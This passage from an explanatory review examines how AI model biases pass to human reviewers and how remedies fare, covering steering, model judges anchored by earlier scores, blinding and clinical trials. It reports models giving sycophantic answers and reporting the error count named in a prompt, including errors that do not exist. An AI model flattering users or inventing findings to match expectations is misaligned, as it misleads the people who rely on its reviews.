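People matched the moderately biased recommendations almost exactly. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that people resisted only when the bias was extreme, but this overstates the resistance, since people still followed extremely biased advice 85 to 91 per cent of the time across both types of job. It also isn't clear that they noticed how extreme the bias was, because someone who follows any advice 90 per cent of the time would favour White candidates in 90 per cent of choices under the extreme bias and 69 per cent under the moderate one, close to the observed 75 per cent.

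The percentages also make the shift look larger than it was, because no choice could contain more than two White candidates. When 90 per cent of choices favoured White candidates, about 63 per cent of the chosen candidates were White, compared with about 50 per cent without advice. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so the advice acted as a tie-breaker. Following it would make little difference to the quality of any one hire, but many such decisions would amount to discrimination.

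People followed advice that went against the stereotype about as much as advice that fit it. Compared with no advice, extremely biased advice moved their choices by 41 percentage points in one direction and 40 in the other. If human and model biases in the same direction added up, advice that fit the stereotype should have had the larger effect. However, participants showed no overall racial preference without advice, so as a group they had little bias to add.

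Wilson and colleagues also used an Implicit Association Test to measure each participant's associations between race and status, and asked participants about their beliefs. If a person's bias adds to a similar bias in the model, people with stronger stereotypes should have been more willing to follow stereotyped advice. Neither measure helped predict their decisions. This is weak evidence against the biases adding up, because the analysis was exploratory and each person made at most four decisions.

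None of the other experiments isolates addition. In the study of faces, the network had learned a human bias, but the people who worked with it had lost that bias before they began. Working alone, they said "sad" 52 per cent of the time in their first block and 49 per cent in the next four. Even after working with the network, they remained less biased than it was. The experiment had no network biased towards "happy" for comparison.

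Glickman and Sharot may have come closer to testing a bias that people and models share. They used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent showed White men. After seeing some of these pictures, people more often chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not. Participants may well have held this stereotype already, but the experiment included no pictures that leaned the other way, so it can't show whether a shared bias is easier to pass on than a new one.

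Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people more readily follow human-like aids, but measured this only when the person and the aid disagreed on a yes-or-no question. The person had therefore not made the same mistake as the aid, so this is not a case of their biases adding up either.

The puzzles that Shaw and Nave used could directly test whether a shared bias makes people more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answer, because many people are already drawn to the same wrong answer. Dolan does not say whether the chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones. A researcher could give some participants the tempting wrong answer and others a wrong answer that few people would think of. On the puzzle about 100 machines making 100 widgets, for example, the chatbot could give one group the answer 100 minutes and the other group 40 minutes. If people accepted both answers equally often, deference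 would be enough to explain the result. If they accepted 100 more often, the difference would show how much the shared bias increased acceptance.

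## Ways to keep a model's bias out of the review

People accept many of a model's wrong answers even when they are paid to be right, so just telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to protect a review. Researchers have tested more specific remedies, including trying to make the model less biased, having another model check its answers, and changing what reviewers see and when.

### Asking for several estimates

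Rewording the request is the easiest remedy, but it can make a bias worse. In tests by Bini and colleagues, telling a model to be rational helped only slightly. Huang and colleagues told three models from 2024 to think carefully and use only objective facts, then measured how often the models gave the same answer with a bias trigger as without it. That share rose from 18 to 24 per cent in tests of framing, but fell from 43 to 22 per cent in tests of hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate rewards too much weight.

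Another approach is to ask for several estimates and average them, which can make one person's guesses more accurate. The benefit depends on how closely the estimates move together:

variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

The variance of the average of n estimates is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, where s² is the variance of a single estimate and r is the correlation between any two. If s² is 100, averaging five independent estimates cuts the variance to 20, but with a correlation of 0.8 it falls only to 84. Averaging does not reduce any bias the estimates share. When a model lists five estimates in one answer, the earlier ones are part of the input for the later ones, so the correlation is probably high.

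In November 2026, Jhang reported 45 statistical tests, all fixed in advance, on recent models including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Some measured the biases themselves, and others measured the effect of asking for five weighted estimates. Eleven showed a reliable effect, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth attention. In that test, asking for five estimates made gpt-oss-120B's answers worse. The prompt stated that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100 per cent, and the request moved the model's answers about 11 points further from that. No estimate can exceed 100, so any spread among the five pulls their average down. But the same request moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers about 4 points closer to 100.

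In a follow-up, Jhang asked models for several estimates, with or without a weight for each. Asking for weights raised the average error on Bayes' rule problems by 2.75 percentage points. Once a model had supplied weights, using them instead of a plain average made almost no difference, so the request itself caused the harm.

The order of the estimates may matter too. In a pilot with only four problems per format, GPT-4o-mini's average error rose from 10.9 to 19.3 points when it listed five estimates freely. It fell to 7.3 when the model first committed to one estimate and then listed five in ascending order. Four problems are too few to recommend that format, but developers who want to use several estimates should test their exact wording on the model they plan to use.

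### Steering a model's internal state

Developers can also intervene inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In work from April 2026, Huang and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that appears alongside biased answers, and subtracted it while the model was running.

They wrote pairs of prompts that both described a mental shortcut. One prompt encouraged the model to rely on the shortcut, and the other warned that it could mislead. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt gave them a direction, which they used as follows:

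steered activations = activations − α × direction

Here α sets the strength of the subtraction. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for the encouraging prompts and (1, 1) for the warnings. The difference is (2, 0), which scales to (1, 0) at length one. With α at 1.5, subtracting α times this direction changes activations of (3, 1) to (1.5, 1).

Steering reduced the bias score by 26 to 32 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B at the best settings. Huang and colleagues also say in the abstract that Llama's abilities hardly suffered, but they measured those abilities at a much weaker setting, where bias fell by only 5 to 9 per cent. The table shows two of the four types of bias.

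| Model and bias | α for the largest useful bias reduction | α in the ability tests | Bias reduction in the ability tests | Average change on 25 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, errors of judgement | 2.6 | 0.1 | 6% | +0.1 points |
| Llama, favouring the first option | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen, errors of judgement | 3.0 | 2.2 | 14% | −19.0 points |
| Qwen, favouring the first option | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15% | −1.1 points |

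Steering Qwen away from errors of judgement, such as anchoring, lowered its score on a medical exam by about 50 points, a loss few hospitals would accept.

It is also doubtful that the method targets bias at all. Huang and colleagues repeated the steering with 100 random directions. The learned direction did not do significantly better than the random ones in any of the eight combinations of model and bias type, and it did slightly worse in three. Steering may therefore reduce the bias score mostly by disrupting the model, since a model that no longer answers properly may also stop giving the biased answer. In a preliminary test, setting α to just 0.5 cut accuracy on ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, from 100 to about 7 per cent.

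Even a better version would have limited use because it requires access to a model's activations, which companies that buy a commercial model don't have. Each new model would also need its own direction, since the directions for Llama and Qwen were almost unrelated.

### Would the remaining errors be harder to foresee?

Schneier and Sanders want models to make more human-like mistakes because existing checks are designed to catch such mistakes. If they are right, removing human-like biases could make a model harder to review. Neither Jhang nor Huang and colleagues tested whether people could foresee the errors that remained, but some of those errors look unfamiliar. One example is doubting that something happened just after reading that it did, which a person would rarely do. A reviewer also wouldn't expect a treatment for anchoring to damage a model's medical knowledge.

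Removing a model's bias can make the reviewed estimates less accurate if doing so adds random error. Suppose a model's cost estimates are always 10 too low, which gives a mean squared error of 100. A reviewer who knows this can add 10 to each estimate and remove the error completely. If a developer then eliminates the bias but adds random error with a variance of 50, the model's mean squared error falls to 50. The reviewer can no longer correct it, so the error in the reviewed estimates rises from 0 to 50.

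This happens only if the reviewer knows about the bias and corrects for it. A manager who has read the same irrelevant number as the model probably won't do so, and would be better off with the scattered estimates. Removing a bias therefore seems most worthwhile when reviewers share it and there is no independent check.

### Earlier scores and the model judge

A model judge is a model that checks another model's work. It reads a task, an answer and a set of scoring rules, then returns a score or verdict. Judges rate answers for training, filter content and decide whether a draft needs another revision. When a revised draft comes back, the judge's prompt may still contain the score from the previous round.

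In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (August 2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested whether seeing a text's earlier score affects the score a model gives it. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the models saw only the task, the text and the rules. In another, they also saw a note saying that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

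The note reliably lowered the average score from seven of the eight judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. The effect was near zero in two Llama models, and overall it was weakest for reviews of computer code.

It is less certain that this is anchoring. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the experiment can't show that a high score would pull the next one up. In one writing task, the score GPT-4.1 gave dropped from 5 to between 4 and 5 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, which suggests that it responded more to the note than to the number. In a summarising task, though, higher earlier scores led to higher new ones. A genuine earlier score would also be reasonable evidence about a text, and the prompt didn't reveal that this one was random. The harm comes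 when someone counts the new score as independent confirmation of the old one.

The researchers then used 441 real messages that people had sorted into three classes, from compliant to prohibited. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 per cent of these errors when it didn't see the old label, and 11.3 per cent when it did. When the researchers attached wrong labels to the messages the older model had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76 to 68 per cent.

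Warning models to disregard earlier verdicts had mixed results. With the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the second group of messages was 74 per cent whether or not it saw the wrong label. But in the summarising task, the score dropped slightly more with the warning than without it, and asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop by about half. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave out the earlier scores.

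### Telling a model how many errors to find

In July 2026, Yang asked models to find errors in passages from essays by learners of English, and included error counts in the prompts. These counts strongly affected how many errors GPT and Claude models reported, but barely affected the two Gemini models. Yang also checked whether the models had found the right errors.

When the prompt didn't say how many errors a passage contained, GPT-5.4 reported about seven too many. When the prompt gave the true number, its score for matching the count rose from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1, but its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at 0.20. Judged by the count alone, it would have seemed to be proofreading almost perfectly.

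False numbers in the prompt made the reviews noticeably worse. One passage contained four errors, and GPT-4o found one of them when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number as six, it reported six errors, but five were unfounded, including complaints about spaces that did not exist. On another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported two instead of eleven when the prompt gave the number as two. The effect on a review is the same whether the models were anchored or only following instructions. The number didn't sway the Gemini models, but that isn't clearly a strength either, because both reported too few errors with every prompt.

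### Chains of model reviewers

Both studies matter when one model's review is included in the next model's prompt. Suppose a judge passes a good draft 70 per cent of the time when it sees no earlier score and 48 per cent of the time when it sees a failing one, the drop found for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With two independent judges, a good draft passes at least once 91 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). If the second judge sees the first one's failing score, this falls to 84 per cent (1 − 0.3 × 0.52), because the second judge is less likely to reverse the first one's mistake. Similarly, a review that reports two errors could lead the next reviewer to stop after finding two.

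Developers can stop reviewers from copying earlier verdicts by giving each one only the work and the criteria, then combining the verdicts. The reviewers would still not be fully independent, because most of the overlap in their mistakes would remain. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as the older model to 66 per cent of the misclassified messages when it had not seen that label, and to 82 per cent when it had. The overlap without seeing the label fits the wider evidence that models make similar mistakes. Neither study tested chains of three or more models, so it is unknown whether the effect of seeing earlier verdicts builds up from one reviewer to the next.

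### Hiding information instead of asking a model to ignore it

Christian and Mazor (2026) report in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that leaving information out works better than asking a model to disregard it. They gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Some versions mentioned the person's race and gender, and others left them out. The researchers measured how far these details moved each model's log odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no".

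| What the model received | Average shift, Qwen2.5-7B | Average shift, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A second version without them, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A shift of 3.85 turns even odds into a 98 per cent chance of one answer. All three remedies in the table made the shift larger, which means individual applicants got answers further from the ones the model would have given without the details. But the remedies reduced most of the average differences between groups, so someone who compared only approval rates by race and gender might conclude that the instructions had worked.

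The method that worked was sending the redacted case to a fresh copy of the model and showing the copy's answer to the original. This brought the decisions close to the blind ones and greatly reduced sycophancy when the hidden detail was the user's opinion. In a minority of cases, the original model overrode the blind copy's answer in the user's favour.

Christian and Mazor also let the models decide when to consult a blind copy. GPT-4.1 consulted one in only 24 per cent of cases when the prompt told it to ignore race and gender, and it sometimes left in a pronoun that revealed the person's gender. A developer would do better to build the redaction into the procedure than to leave it to the model.

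### Recording a judgement before seeing the model's answer

Human reviewers can also write down their own answer before seeing the model's, so that the model can't influence it and any disagreement is visible. The evidence that this improves decisions is weaker than one might expect. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked through diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some used it from the start, and others recorded their own assessment first.

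Doctors who consulted the model first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after seeing the model's answer. The difference between the two final scores was not statistically significant. The model-first group did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect treatment most directly. This may be because the model alone scored 87 per cent, so doctors gained by following it. The trial compared overall scores, which don't measure how often each group caught the model's mistakes.

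The trial's procedure also failed to keep the model's judgement independent of the doctors', which matters to anyone copying it. Doctors who answered before seeing the model's analysis pasted their answers into its prompt. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses far more often than when it had not seen them.

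Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much a clinician's notes can mislead a model, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 settings of eight models. When the prompt included notes from a simulated clinician who had missed the right diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was significant in 14 of the 21 settings. It was 30 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning effort was unaffected. With expert notes, the models listed the right diagnosis 20 points more often, but those notes contained it, so some of the gain was copying.

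Hiding the clinician's view keeps bad notes from misleading the model, but it also removes useful information when the notes are good. In the three models tested, telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes. A hospital could also get the model's answer twice, once without the notes and once with them, and show both answers to the doctor.

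The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of the steps that expert raters thought could be fatal. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged across models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that reached the final output from 32 to 5 per cent. The filter can't remove a harmful step that a model repeats nearly every time, and it would also discard good ideas that the model rarely suggests.

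### Opposing arguments and withheld answers

Reviewers can also read an argument for the opposite answer. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people who saw arguments for both answers corrected more of the model's errors, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The method therefore suits reviews where catching errors matters more than overall accuracy.

Teaching people to look for alternatives by themselves has a poor record. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing, a set of techniques for making doctors stop and reconsider, did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

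A developer can instead withhold the answers a model is most likely to get wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians first judged three cases alone, then six with a model that showed either all its predictions or only some. Withholding some predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present. They may have taken a missing prediction as reassurance. If so, the screen should state that the model has withheld its answer and that this is not a negative result.

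### Measuring the overlap before adoption

All these remedies work better if an organisation knows where its reviewers and its model make the same mistakes. Amoei and colleagues propose a hospital audit that would measure this. After adoption, doctors would record their judgement before seeing the model's, and any disagreement would go to a second doctor working independently.

In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the first doctor is wrong on 80, only the model on 60, and both on 15. The second doctor would therefore see at least 140 cases where the first doctor and the model disagree. If the first doctor and the model gave the same wrong diagnosis in the other 15, nobody would flag those errors. If the second doctor were right on 90 per cent of the 140, another 14 errors would remain, for a total of 29, compared with 95 for one doctor alone. The second doctor would probably do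 worse than 90 per cent, because cases that cause disagreement tend to be hard.

This is still a proposal, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a comparison on its own cases. They also recommend repeating the test with doctors using the model, because doctors may learn to defer to it. A hospital that found the model and its doctors shared too many errors could limit the model to the kinds of cases where their errors differ.

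### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. It doesn't prescribe when overseers should see that output. The duty was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

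Knowing that a model can be wrong may not help reviewers much on its own. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how AI works and where it fails. The doctors' accuracy still fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when the model's recommendations were wrong.
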